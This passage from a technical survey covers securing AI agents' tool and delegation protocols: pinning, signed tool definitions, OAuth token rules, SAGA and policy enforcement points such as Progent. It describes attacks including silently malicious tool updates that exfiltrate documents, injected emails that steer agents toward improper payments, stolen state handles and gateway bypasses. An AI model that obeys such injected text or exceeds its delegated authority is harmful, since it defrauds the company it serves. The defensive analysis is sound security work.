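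A remote server gives the client no file to hash, and its operator can replace the code between two calls without changing the description. Pinning therefore protects least against remote servers, which are the easiest to add at run time because the client doesn't have to install anything.

### How caching affects when a client notices

A client can compare hashes only when it fetches the tool list, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows the server to change its tools before a cached list expires. The default lifetime of a cached list is zero in the official Python library, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, and in the PHP library. Sample code in the PHP library's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, sets the tool list's lifetime to one hour.

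Suppose the client fetches a tool list at 9:00 that is valid for one hour, and the server changes a description at 9:05. The client may not notice the change until 10:00. This delay does little harm if the danger lies in the description, because the model also reads the old text until then. A check at each fetch catches the new text before the model reads it.

The delay matters more when an honest provider changes the code and the description together. From 9:05 the tool may store data it previously discarded, while the client still relies on the old description, which doesn't mention the change. A change notice from the provider's server would end the delay by making the cached list stale at once.

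Long tool lists arrive in pages that can expire at different times, so hashing each tool separately is safer than hashing the whole list. If a server allows its list to be stored and shared, a gateway between the clients and the server can check one copy for the whole company, but any bad description it misses will reach everyone.

### Signed tool definitions

A hash shows that a definition has changed but not who wrote it. In *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose adding digital signatures to MCP. The provider signs each definition with a private key that only the provider holds, and the client verifies the signature with the matching public key.

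The client first rejects any definition without a valid signature. It asks the user to approve a tool it has not seen before, and asks again when the version number rises. If the hash changes but the version number does not, the client reports possible tampering and also asks for approval. If the server presents an older version than the one the user approved, the published pseudocode logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy. That policy should normally block the tool, because an attacker could otherwise bring back an old definition that has a known weakness and a signature that is still valid.

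An ETDI tool definition can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests the service behind the tool accepts and the responses it returns. If the provider changes the contract, the definition changes too and needs a new version.

The paper's own example shows that this approach can miss a silent change to a tool's code. A tool called Daily Wallpaper sets a new background picture. Without changing the version number from 1.0, its provider later changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as protection against such attacks, but the tool can accept the same requests and return the same responses as before, so neither the contract nor its hash has to change. The signed definition also lists the permissions the tool needs, but something outside the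 definition has to enforce them.

The researchers published demonstration code but no measurements of security, delay or the number of approval requests. The number of requests could determine whether ETDI works in practice, since users who receive many about harmless updates may stop reading them.

### Signed agent cards

A2A already has a signature format for agent cards, and Ghumare describes how it works in version 1.0. The publisher converts the card to a standard form and signs it. The signature identifies the key and can include a web address where clients can fetch it. The client rebuilds the standard form and verifies the signature. If an attacker copies the finance agent's card and changes only the address that receives tasks, verification fails.

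The client also needs to know in advance whose keys to accept. Otherwise an attacker can write a new card, sign it with their own key and link to that key, and the signature will be valid. Ghumare notes that, under the specification, the client first verifies the signature and then separately decides whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, publishers may sign their cards, and clients should verify signatures when present. An attacker can bypass this check by removing the signature, so the client should refuse unsigned cards for important partners such as the finance agent.

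According to AG2's *card signing* documentation, a secure connection authenticates only the server that delivers an agent's card, whereas a signature stays with the card when a registry stores it or passes it on. Developers who use AG2, a framework for building agents, have to install the signing component separately, so an agent that supports A2A does not necessarily verify cards.

### Origin and good conduct

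The main objection to these signatures is that they prove where a tool came from but not that it is safe. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed all sixteen versions with the same key, and the signature on the malicious version would have been as valid as the others.

The objection is correct, but some attacks depend on a false origin. A client that required Postmark's signature would have rejected every version of postmark-mcp, even the harmless ones. Signatures also let a client detect changes made to a definition in transit, and let a company block everything from one publisher after an incident.

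A signature's value depends on what the client already knows about the publisher. A valid signature would show that the outside firm wrote the currency tool's description, but the purchasing company would still have no reason to trust that firm. Unsupervised discovery often leads to unknown providers like this one, and signing helps less with them than with established suppliers.

### Four stages of evidence about behaviour

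*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) collects evidence about what a tool does in four stages. It first examines the tool's description and other documentation. It then records the tool's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start programs or use the network. Next, it runs the tool on sample inputs with imitations of outside services and observes what the tool accesses, sends or changes. Finally, it analyses the source code for behaviour that did not occur in the test.

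The system turns this evidence into simple facts, such as "sends data over the network" or "does something its description omits", then applies written rules to decide whether to admit the tool, possibly with restrictions or a warning. A separate part of ToolGuardian decides on individual calls at run time.

The test set contained eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. The researchers made the malicious tools by modifying real open-source tools while keeping their normal functions and descriptions. For example, one uploaded database records and another deleted items from GitHub projects. The table shows the decisions under the written rules as evidence accumulated.

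| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools admitted with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Plus system calls | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Plus test runs | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 | 6 |

When the rules used only descriptions, they rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones, which is unsurprising because the attacks had left the descriptions unchanged. When the rules also used system calls, they still rejected five malicious tools but no harmless ones. Ravindran and Deochake say that system calls improved the result by exposing malicious activity that the descriptions had hidden, but their counts suggest that the main gain was fewer false alarms.

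Checking source code revealed one more malicious tool but led to two false rejections. One of the wrongly rejected tools was a terminal controller that could run programs, execute code and capture the screen. These abilities are dangerous, but a legitimate administrative tool may need them.

None of the eight harmless tools was admitted without restrictions at any stage. After the test runs, the two malicious tools that the rules had not rejected received only a restriction or a warning, much as the harmless tools did. The benefit of admitting tools this way depends on whether the restrictions would stop the malicious tools' hidden behaviour.

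The researchers also replaced the written rules with a simpler scoring program and with a language model, gpt-oss-120b. All three performed equally well after the test runs. With source code added, the scoring program rejected all eight malicious tools but also five harmless ones. The language model matched the written rules at that stage, using an average of 2,156 input tokens and 584 output tokens per tool. Those counts cover only the final decision, and the paper has no figures for the resources used to collect the evidence. The researchers report that running the written rules took negligible computing time and that designing and checking them took more work.

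Sixteen tools are too few for reliable error rates. Even if the rates were exact, the rules would reject many harmless tools in a large catalogue. If 10 of 1,000 tools were malicious, the rates for the full evidence imply that the rules would reject about 9 of those 10 and about 248 harmless tools. A reviewer would have to find the 9 among more than 250 rejections.

An attacker can also write code that behaves well during the test and misbehaves only on a certain date or with a certain input. Source analysis may find such code, but only if the source is available. The company could read the remote currency server's description and send it test requests, but could not trace its system calls or inspect its code. A tool that anyone can add at run time may therefore offer little more evidence than its own description.

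### Analysing everything a tool could do

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could extend code analysis to remote servers. A program traces data through a tool's code and lists the tool's possible effects, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. The server sends this list to the client, which compares it with the user's policy.

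One example is a tool described as writing text to a file. Its code also sends its name and the length of the text to an outside service. The analysis detects this network connection, so a client working on confidential code can refuse the tool.

The analysis has to cover every possible input. It can detect that the tool writes to a file, but the file's location may not be known until the model calls the tool. If a policy allows writing only in the project folder, the analysis alone must reject the tool. The researchers therefore ask the developer to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual location at run time. A second analysis verifies that the developer has sandboxed every such operation and has not altered the sandboxes' settings.

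They tested the method on a real MCP server for programming, using three scenarios that each had an acceptable and a harmful version. In one case, they had added the undisclosed reporting to the server.

| Protection | Harmful versions blocked (of 3) | Acceptable versions allowed (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 1 | 2 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 | 2 |
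| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

Only one of the harmful versions involved a tool that did something its description omitted. In the other two, the tools worked as described, but the model used them to write a file to the wrong folder or publish a secret key. The perfect score is therefore based on a single example of the problem admission checks are meant to find. The researchers also supplied the correct policy for each case and reported no figures for delay or computing resources used.

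A client using a remote server must know that the server is running the same code that the program analysed. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware on the server provides evidence of what software it is running. This could close the gap that pinning leaves, but their prototype does not include it, and it would require the server's operator to cooperate and install suitable hardware. The prototype supports only tools written in Rust, and the researchers expect more false rejections for Python and JavaScript, which many MCP servers use.

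### Closed catalogues and open discovery

A company could avoid unsupervised discovery by restricting agents to a closed catalogue, but an agent may then be unable to finish a task that nobody foresaw. Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that administrators could become a bottleneck, but they don't measure how many tasks would fail or how long users would wait. If approval takes weeks, employees may start connecting tools without permission.

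The MCP Registry's maintainers take the opposite approach and keep their index open so that others can decide what to exclude. This makes specialised tools easier to find. It also suits agents that read public web pages and have no credentials or private data, since they could try an unknown remote server at fairly low risk.

The NSA advises caution with discovering tools at run time unless the system verifies a tool's origin or checks authorisation. Verifying the origin alone is not enough for an agent that handles payments, because the unknown currency firm could pass that check by proving that it owns its domain.

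It is better to let such an agent search openly but require approval before it connects to anything new. The purchasing assistant could report that it needs a currency converter and suggest one. A reviewer would then examine the provider, test the tool, pin its definition and add it to the catalogue. The invoice for 4,200 euros would have to wait for this review, but later ones would not. A company with foreign suppliers can predict that it will need currency conversion, so it could also approve a converter before the first foreign-currency invoice arrives.

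## Proving who is calling and on whose behalf

Once a company has approved a payment tool, the tool's server still has to authenticate callers, which means establishing who is making each request. Authorization determines what a caller may do. Delegation means giving another party permission to act on one's behalf, as the employee does by asking the purchasing assistant to pay this week's invoices.

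A system can handle authentication and authorization correctly and still fail to identify who delegated the request. Suppose the finance agent logs in to the bank for every payment with the same service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The bank sees the same caller whether an employee, a colleague or an attacker's email started the request. It can't apply the employee's spending limit, and its records name only the finance agent.

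Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes the same gap in MCP. The protocol does not inherently carry the user's identity from the host to the server, so a server with extensive privileges may act without identifying the user who made the request. A separate access token for each user can supply that identity.

### How an access token works in MCP

MCP's authorization rules use OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a program use a service for someone without learning that person's password. After the user agrees, an authorization server issues the program an access token, a string that the program sends with each request.

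Suppose `pay_invoice` runs on a remote MCP server at `https://pay.example.com`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the finance agent's client would obtain a token as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with status code 401 and points to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client looks up the authorization server's details and identifies itself there.
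3. The client opens a browser page where the user can approve the request, which names the MCP server and the permissions the client wants.
4. The authorization server returns a code through the browser. The client exchanges the code for a token and proves that it started the request, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server validates it each time.

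| Property of the token | Example | Check by the MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorization server | Did an authorization server it trusts issue the token? |
| Audience | `https://pay.example.com` | Is the token for this server? |
| Scope | `invoices:pay` | Does the permission cover this operation? |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Is the token still valid? |

If a call needs a permission that the token lacks, the server should answer with status code 403 and name the missing scope. The client should then request a new token with its earlier scopes plus the new one. This saves the user from approving the same permissions repeatedly, but an agent's permissions tend to accumulate as a result.

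Anyone who steals such a token can use it until it expires. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived tokens, though it sets no maximum lifetime.

### Why a server must not pass a token on

Suppose the payment server needs a supplier's details from the company's vendor database. It could forward the finance agent's token, but the database would have to accept a token issued for a different server. The database could not tell whether the request came from the payment server, the finance agent, or someone else who had obtained the token.

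The danger is greatest with servers outside the company. If the purchasing assistant used one token everywhere, its first call to `convert_currency` would give an unknown firm a credential for the company's own systems. Audience binding prevents this because each internal server would reject a token issued for the currency server.

MCP servers must reject tokens intended for other servers and must not forward the tokens they receive. A server that calls another service needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. Clients must always name the intended server when they request a token, but Model Context Protocol notes that the token is bound to that server only if the authorization server supports it.

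A server that connects users to someone else's service can also become a confused deputy while obtaining a token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that uses one fixed client identity with the outside service. After a user has consented once, a browser cookie may let the service skip the consent page. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service skips the consent page because it recognises the identity and the cookie, and the authorization code goes to the attacker. The MCP server must therefore ask for the user's consent separately for each newly registered client.

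### Five versions of the rules

MCP began without an authorization framework and has changed its authorization rules in every version since. The table follows the history in Dhamsania (2026), *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, and adds one item from the July release post.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| March 2025 | A framework that uses OAuth 2.1 |
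| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents become a recommended way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Clients must validate the issuer and keep credentials separate for each issuer; dynamic registration becomes deprecated |

Issuer validation guards against the mix-up attack. An agent that uses many servers may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker could control one of them. The attacker tries to get the client to hand over a code or token issued by a legitimate authorization server. Under the July rules, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser, then compares it with the `iss` value in the response. If they differ, the client must not send the code anywhere.

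The protection has a gap because authorization servers "should" include `iss` but don't have to. If a server neither advertises support for `iss` nor sends it, the client proceeds without the check. Dhamsania advises developers to validate the issuer before validation becomes mandatory, but clients must already validate any `iss` value they receive. The maintainers expect a later version to require authorization servers to send `iss`.

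The second change concerns the credentials a client program uses to identify itself. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* requires clients to store these credentials under the name of the issuer that provided them. If an MCP server starts pointing to a different authorization server, the client must not present its old credentials to the new one.

Dynamic registration let a program register itself with any authorization server that supported it. This suited agents that connect to new servers at run time, but it worked poorly for administrators. According to Model Context Protocol, administrators could find hundreds or thousands of records for one application, and the registration address let unauthenticated callers write to a database. Clients also had no way to learn whether their registration was still valid. Some registered again at every login, according to Parecki (2025).

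With a client metadata document, the program's identifier is a web address, such as `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`. The authorization server fetches the document from that address and checks that the identifier inside it matches the address exactly. The document also lists the program's name and the addresses where the server may send authorization codes. An impostor that copies the name still can't publish a document at the program's domain.

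This identifies the software's publisher, not the particular agent or the person using it. It is also weaker for desktop programs, because they receive the code at an address on the user's own computer, where another program can pose as the client. Because of this risk, the specification recommends that authorization servers show extra warnings.

### What remains optional

Authorization as a whole is still optional in MCP, as it was in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An operator can meet MCP's requirement for access controls with another method. Local servers should not use the OAuth procedure. They take credentials from their environment (the settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts), so the rules on audience and scope do not apply to them.

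MCP has had an OAuth framework since March 2025, so Dhamsania goes too far in writing that the protocol never standardised how callers prove their identity. Still, a company can't assume that any given server uses it. Dhamsania also warns that older servers may not have been updated, but doesn't measure how many.

### Checking a state handle against the caller

The handles that replaced MCP's sessions in July, such as `basket_id`, pass through the conversation as ordinary text. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) argued for replacing sessions partly because client programs disagreed about what a session was. ChatGPT, for example, opened a new session for every tool call. Handles also let several subagents fill the same basket while each uses its own browser.

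The drawback is that more people and programs can see a handle. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of subagents. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) describes how text injected into a support ticket or a tool's response could help an attacker obtain a handle. Backslash Security, a vendor, adds that handles have no built-in connection to a user, so each developer has to write the code that checks whose handle it is.

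Kale's title is accurate only for servers that treat possession of the handle as permission. Alexander compares a handle to the identifier in a Google Docs address. Many people may see the identifier, but only those with access can open the document. If the server checks on every call that the authenticated caller owns the basket, a thief with a different account can't use the handle to access it.

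For servers without authentication, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of randomness, which makes guessing them impractical. This does not help if an attacker reads a handle before it expires.

The check also depends on how the server identifies the caller. If all employees reach the shopping server through one service account, every basket appears to have the same owner, and any employee's agent can use any basket. Long-running tasks need the same protection because a task identifier can outlast the connection that created it.

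### Authority that only shrinks

A token normally covers one step, from a client to a server. A delegation chain has several steps, and each one should leave the next agent with the same authority or less. Let U be the actions the user may take, A₁ to Aₙ the actions each agent in the chain may take, and T the actions the task needs. The effective authority E is their intersection, the actions that appear in all of the sets:

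E = U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ∩ T

Adding an agent adds another set to the intersection, which can remove actions but never add any. The purchasing company might set these limits:

| Source of the limit | Permitted payments |
|---|---|
| Employee | Up to $10,000 to registered vendors |
| Purchasing assistant | Up to $5,000 to registered vendors |
| Finance agent | Up to $100,000 to anyone |
| Task | Invoices due this week |
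| Effective authority | Up to $5,000 to registered vendors with invoices due this week |

At 1.15 dollars to the euro, the 4,200-euro invoice comes to $4,830, so the payment can go ahead. If an email leads the assistant to request a payment to an unknown vendor, the request fails, even though the finance agent has the power to pay anyone.

If every agent inherits the caller's full rights, the assistant, the finance agent and any further agent could do everything the employee can, which might include reading personnel files or signing contracts. An attacker who misled any one of these agents could try to use all those rights. The ServiceNow case had this weakness, because the second agent had the administrator's access to both tickets. Access limited to the task would have covered only the ticket that the administrator had asked the first agent to process.

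Applying the rule literally to technical permissions would leave no overlap between the employee's and the finance agent's, because the employee has no login for the bank account. The company therefore has to express everyone's authority in shared terms, such as the right to order a payment of a certain size. It also has to decide who defines the task. If the assistant's model works out the task's limits after reading the mail, an attacker's email can widen them. A list of open purchase orders would be a safer way to determine which payments are due.

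MCP does not enforce the intersection rule. When one server calls another service, the specification requires a separate token, but it does not require that token to have a narrower scope or to name the original user.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, apply a similar rule to calls that wait for approval while the tool changes. A call that creates a repository without specifying its visibility makes it private in version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server but public in version 1.3. If an operator returns to version 1.3 while the call is waiting, the approved call will create a public repository instead of a private one.

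When the model first writes a call, Kim and Kang's system records which versions may run it. Later decisions can remove a version from the record but can't add one.

They tested six pending calls. After a version change, three would still have a private effect and three would have a public one. Their system completed the three private calls and blocked the three public ones. Requiring the original version stopped all six, while approving the whole new release completed all six and made three results public. The test is small and concerns versions of a tool, not chains of agents, but it shows that a rule against expanding authority need not block every change.

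### How SAGA controls contact between agents

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer security conference NDSS, describes a system that lets users decide which agents may contact theirs. A central service called the Provider keeps the registers of users and agents and applies each user's rules.

A user registers with the Provider, which verifies their identity through an outside service. The user then registers each agent under an identifier such as `alice@company.com:calendar_agent`, signs the agent's address and keys, and uploads one-time keys that other agents need to contact the agent. An agent can't register itself or its copies.

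The user also writes a contact policy. *SAGA* (2025), an earlier and more detailed version of the paper, gives an example with these rules:

| Who may make contact | One-time keys allowed |
|---|---|
| `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | 15 |
| `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | 10 |
| `*@company.com:*` | 25 |
| `bob@mail.com:*` | 100 |

The asterisk stands for any text. Alice's calendar agent matches the first three rules, but the most specific one applies, so it can obtain 15 keys. If no rule matches, the Provider refuses contact. In the purchasing company, the finance agent's policy could admit only the purchasing assistants of registered employees. The assistant would then make contact as follows:

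1. The assistant asks the Provider for access to the finance agent. The Provider checks the policy and the number of keys left, then returns the finance agent's details and a single one-time key.
2. The assistant verifies the signatures on those details. The two agents connect and check each other's certificates.
3. Each agent combines its own secret key with a public key belonging to the other. The mathematics of this exchange, known as Diffie-Hellman, gives both the same shared key without either revealing its secret.
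4. The finance agent creates an access token and encrypts it with the shared key. The token contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests, and the assistant's public access key.
5. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The finance agent checks that the token belongs to the assistant, has not expired and has requests left.

The assistant does not need to contact the Provider again until the token runs out. If each token allows Q requests, then m requests need m/Q tokens, rounded up. Each token adds a round trip to the Provider plus about 7 milliseconds of cryptography. With 100 requests, a limit of 10 per token and a round trip of 150 milliseconds, the added time is 1.57 seconds, or about 16 milliseconds per request. A higher limit reduces the delay but gives a compromised agent more requests before it needs a new token.

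### SAGA's proofs and costs

The SAGA paper uses Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs for analysing security protocols, to prove that SAGA authenticates agent registration and communication, and keeps the communication secret. The proofs assume an attacker who can intercept and invent messages but can't break the cryptography. They cover a formal model of the protocol, so they don't rule out mistakes in the software that implements it.

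The team also built eight attacks. SAGA rejected seven, including attempts to use an expired token, another agent's token or a false identity. In the eighth, the malicious agent held a valid token, and SAGA accepted its requests until the token reached its limit. The conference slides list all eight as mitigated, although SAGA only limited the damage from the eighth.

SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each of three test tasks, with the two agents and the Provider on different continents and a limit of ten requests per token. Without this delay, arranging a meeting took about 51 seconds, compiling an expense report 28 seconds and writing a blog post 365 seconds, so SAGA added less than 0.6% to even the shortest task. The percentage is small partly because the models were slow, so the delay in seconds is a better guide for faster models. In a scaling test, the Provider had capacity for about 270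 million agents with its database split into seven parts.

All of this depends on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider could, for example, register users without verifying them or give one-time keys to agents that the contact policy excludes. Two of the three researchers also worked on SAGA.

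Their strongest defence has several machines agree on every decision, so that a minority of compromised machines can't change the outcome. It reduced throughput to about 1% of SAGA's for the most common type of request. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of SAGA's throughput, and having test agents probe the Provider's answers kept about 85%, but these methods detect misconduct instead of preventing it. A mixed design reserves the strongest protection for selected agents, which could reasonably include a company's finance agent. Its delay can be as little as twice SAGA's usual delay.

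SAGA also leaves much of the intersection rule to other software. Its contact policy determines who may contact an agent and how often, but the token has no field for a payment limit or a list of permitted actions. An agent's identifier names its owner, so the finance agent can tell whose assistant is calling. If the finance agent then contacts a third agent, that agent can identify the finance agent's owner but not the employee who started the task.

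### When the right agent makes the wrong request

Suppose the currency server returns a false rate, and the assistant asks for $4,990 instead of $4,830. The assistant's token is genuine and meant for the finance agent. The employee asked for the invoice to be paid, the vendor is on the register, and the amount is below the $5,000 limit. Every check of identity and authority succeeds, and the company overpays by $160.

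The same is true of injected text that leads an agent to misuse its own permissions. *SAGA* argued in 2025 that limiting the number of interactions protects against attacks such as the false error message of Triedman and colleagues. Such limits can slow an attack that needs many messages, but one accepted request is enough to make a payment or run a file. The 2026 presentation by Syros and colleagues states more clearly that SAGA does not attempt to defend against prompt injection.

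## Deciding each call by policy

The $4,990 payment passed every identity and authority check because those checks concern the caller, and the error was in the amount. To check the call itself, the company writes a policy defining which payments are allowed, and a program compares each call with that policy before the tool runs.

### What an enforcement point does

Every call must pass through an enforcement point, the component that allows the call, refuses it or holds it for approval. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and the caller's identity, which the token checks have already established. It may also receive context, such as the user's task, earlier calls or the source of each argument.

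A rule for `pay_invoice` could look like this, with amounts in dollars:

```
pay_invoice(vendor, amount)
  allow  if vendor is in approved_vendors and 0 < amount <= 500
  hold   otherwise
```

The finance department keeps the list of approved vendors. The enforcement point looks up the vendor and compares the amount with the two limits, so the same call and the same list always produce the same decision. The rule needs the lower limit because a negative amount also satisfies "at most 500". A payment of $320 to a listed vendor goes through without review. The 4,200-euro invoice comes to $4,830, which is within the assistant's authority but has to wait for a person to review it. That person might also notice if the request were for $4,990, which doesn't match the invoice.

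After a refusal, the agent usually gets an error message with the reason, so it can try something else. An enforcement point can also let a call through in altered form, for example by removing bank details from the result. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a test of 71 calls, of which 54 should pass after an alteration, five should pass unchanged, ten should fail and two should wait. The researchers chose cases in which a policy ought to act, so the proportions in ordinary traffic would differ.

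The rule has to run in ordinary code outside the model. If the company puts it in the finance agent's instructions instead, other text in the model's context can override it, such as an email explaining why this payment is an exception. The enforcement point doesn't take that email as input. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user whose permission to read a calendar note doesn't cover sending a secret to an outside address, regardless of the tool description and even if the user clicks "approve".

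The agent must also be unable to bypass the enforcement point. If the finance agent has the bank credentials and can run commands, it can contact the bank directly. The enforcement point should therefore hold those credentials instead, or the payment server should accept calls only from the enforcement point.

### A gateway or a check inside the agent's program

A gateway is a server between agents and tools. It can apply one set of rules to agents built with different frameworks, and an administrator can change a rule in one place. Because MCP requests now carry the tool's name in an HTTP header, a gateway can route `pay_invoice` calls to the payment server, or refuse tools not on its list, without reading the request body. It does have to read the body to apply the limit of 500, because the arguments are there.

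A malicious client could name `convert_currency` in the header and `pay_invoice` in the body. If the gateway authorizes the header and the server executes the body, the payment goes through. The system must therefore check that the two names match. When Liu removed this check from a working system, two of 18 test attacks succeeded, both of which it had previously blocked.

The check can also run inside the agent's own program. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers both arrangements for its rule system. In proxy mode, the user points the agent's model and MCP addresses at Progent's server without changing any code, so this could work even with closed-source products. However, tools built into the agent never pass through the proxy. In library mode, a developer adds a few lines to the agent's program, and the rules cover the built-in tools too.

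*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a complete runtime of the second kind. The model only proposes actions, and the host program decides whether to carry them out. Local tools, plugins, MCP servers and sub-agents all go through the same permission step. However, the check and the tools may share one process, and Liu points out that a malicious tool adapter there could call the runtime's internal functions or change its data. A company also depends on each team to install the check. For payments, it makes sense to enforce the rule at a gateway or the payment server, and to use checks inside the program for tools that the gateway can't see.

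Liu compared the two arrangements by building the same eight security requirements into a runtime and, separately, into a gateway with its tool server. The requirements include that descriptions grant no authority, that approval can't replace a missing permission, and that each approval works only once. A script made the harmful calls, so the results don't depend on whether the attack would have led a model to make them.

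| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 18) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| No authorization of calls | 18 | 25 |
| Connection checks, with every approval request accepted | 11 | 24 |
| Connection checks, with high-risk requests declined | 3 | 14 |
| Runtime with all eight requirements | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway and server with all eight requirements | 0 | 25 |

The perfect scores are unsurprising because Liu designed the cases around the properties the checks enforce. The comparison is more useful as evidence that a gateway and a runtime can give equal protection if they apply the same rules.

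Neither the gateway nor the runtime slowed the work noticeably. Copying a file took 2.28 milliseconds without a check. The gateway's rules added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds and the runtime added 0.26 to 0.31, while a typical request to GPT-6.1 Sol took 4.6 seconds. All the programs ran on one machine, so a gateway on another machine would also add a network trip.

### Three payments of 450

Suppose the company also limits payments without approval to $1,000 a day. An attacker, or an honest vendor who splits a bill, can keep each payment below $500.

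| Payment | Rule for single calls | Total for the day | Rule with the daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 450 | Allow | 450 | Allow |
| Second, 450 | Allow | 900 | Allow |
| Third, 450 | Allow | 1,350 | Hold |

The original rule allows all three calls, because nothing in the third distinguishes it from the first. Holding the third call requires another condition, `paid_today + amount <= 1000`, and an enforcement point that records what it has already allowed. MCP no longer has sessions that could carry this total, so the company must store it elsewhere. If the company runs several copies of the gateway, they must all use the same total.

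Simultaneous payments can also exceed the limit. If the second and third payments arrive together, both checks may read a total of 450, calculate 900 and allow the payment. The enforcement point therefore has to check the total against the limit and reserve the money in a single step. If the bank doesn't respond, the enforcement point should keep the reservation until someone knows whether the payment went through. The total also has to cover every agent that can pay, or two agents could spend 900 each.

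Rules that concern several events instead of one appear in ordinary software projects. *ActPlane* (2026) took 38 rules from 15 code repositories for a benchmark, and 18 of them were of this kind. The sample was deliberately chosen to include both types, so the proportion doesn't show how often such rules occur.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

The open-source toolkit that Microsoft presented in April 2026 is a general enforcement point between an MCP client and its servers. It scans tool definitions before the model reads them. It then checks each call against rules written in YAML or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar, and allows the call, denies it or requires approval. It also inspects the server's response before passing it to the agent.

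Each agent has a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls after violations and can recover. Four privilege levels limit what agents may do, and an operator can stop an agent immediately. Microsoft measured a delay of less than a millisecond per call for typical rule sets.

The 26.67% violation rate in Microsoft's internal test was for a model with only written instructions. The announcement doesn't report the rate for the same 60 prompts with the toolkit switched on, or how many of the 15 valid prompts the toolkit would have blocked, so the test doesn't establish how well the toolkit works. By Microsoft's own assessment, the toolkit fully covers seven of the ten MCP risks listed by the security organisation OWASP.

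In April the toolkit could not detect when a series of allowed calls together did harm. If each of the three payments met the rule for single calls, the toolkit would have allowed them all. Microsoft planned to add rules for whole workflows and a way for agents to declare their plans in advance so the toolkit could check them. Without such rules, a company using the toolkit would need its payment server to enforce the daily limit.

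### Progent

A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions and can specify what happens after a refusal. In a simplified form of its notation, the payment rule becomes two rules:

```
forbid pay_invoice
  when not (vendor in ["Alder", "Birch"] and 0 < amount and amount <= 500)
  fallback request user inspection

allow pay_invoice
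  when vendor in ["Alder", "Birch"] and 0 < amount and amount <= 500
```

Progent applies the forbidding rules first. The first rule refers an unusual payment to a person, and the second allows the others. With only the second rule, an unusual payment would match no rule, and Progent would block it with an error message. Blocking by default is useful when an agent discovers tools by itself, because a new tool can't run until a rule allows it. The conditions refer only to the current call's arguments, so they can't express the daily limit.

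Writing a policy for every possible task would take too long, so Shi and colleagues have a language model draft one from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a change. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

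A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy may allow only what the old one allowed. Lowering the limit from 500 to 300 for the same vendors meets this rule. Lowering it to 300 while allowing any vendor does not, because the agent could then pay vendors that the old policy excluded. Progent treats this as an expansion, which needs approval. It uses the term monotonic confinement for the guarantee that, without approval, the agent's permissions can shrink but never grow.

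AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy, without any later changes, reduced it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of the users' tasks with Progent as without it.

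In these main tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this to imitate a careless user, but it means that monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the 1.0% attack rate. That result depended on the model that maintained the policy not proposing the permissions an attacker wanted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool result could lead Progent's updates to relax the policy. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the bad expansions. With careful human review, the attack rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would always reject a malicious recipient.

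Shi and colleagues do not report the delay. Checking a call against the rules should be fast, but maintaining the policy can require two more model requests after a tool call, one to decide whether the policy needs to change and one to write the change.

### AgentSpec

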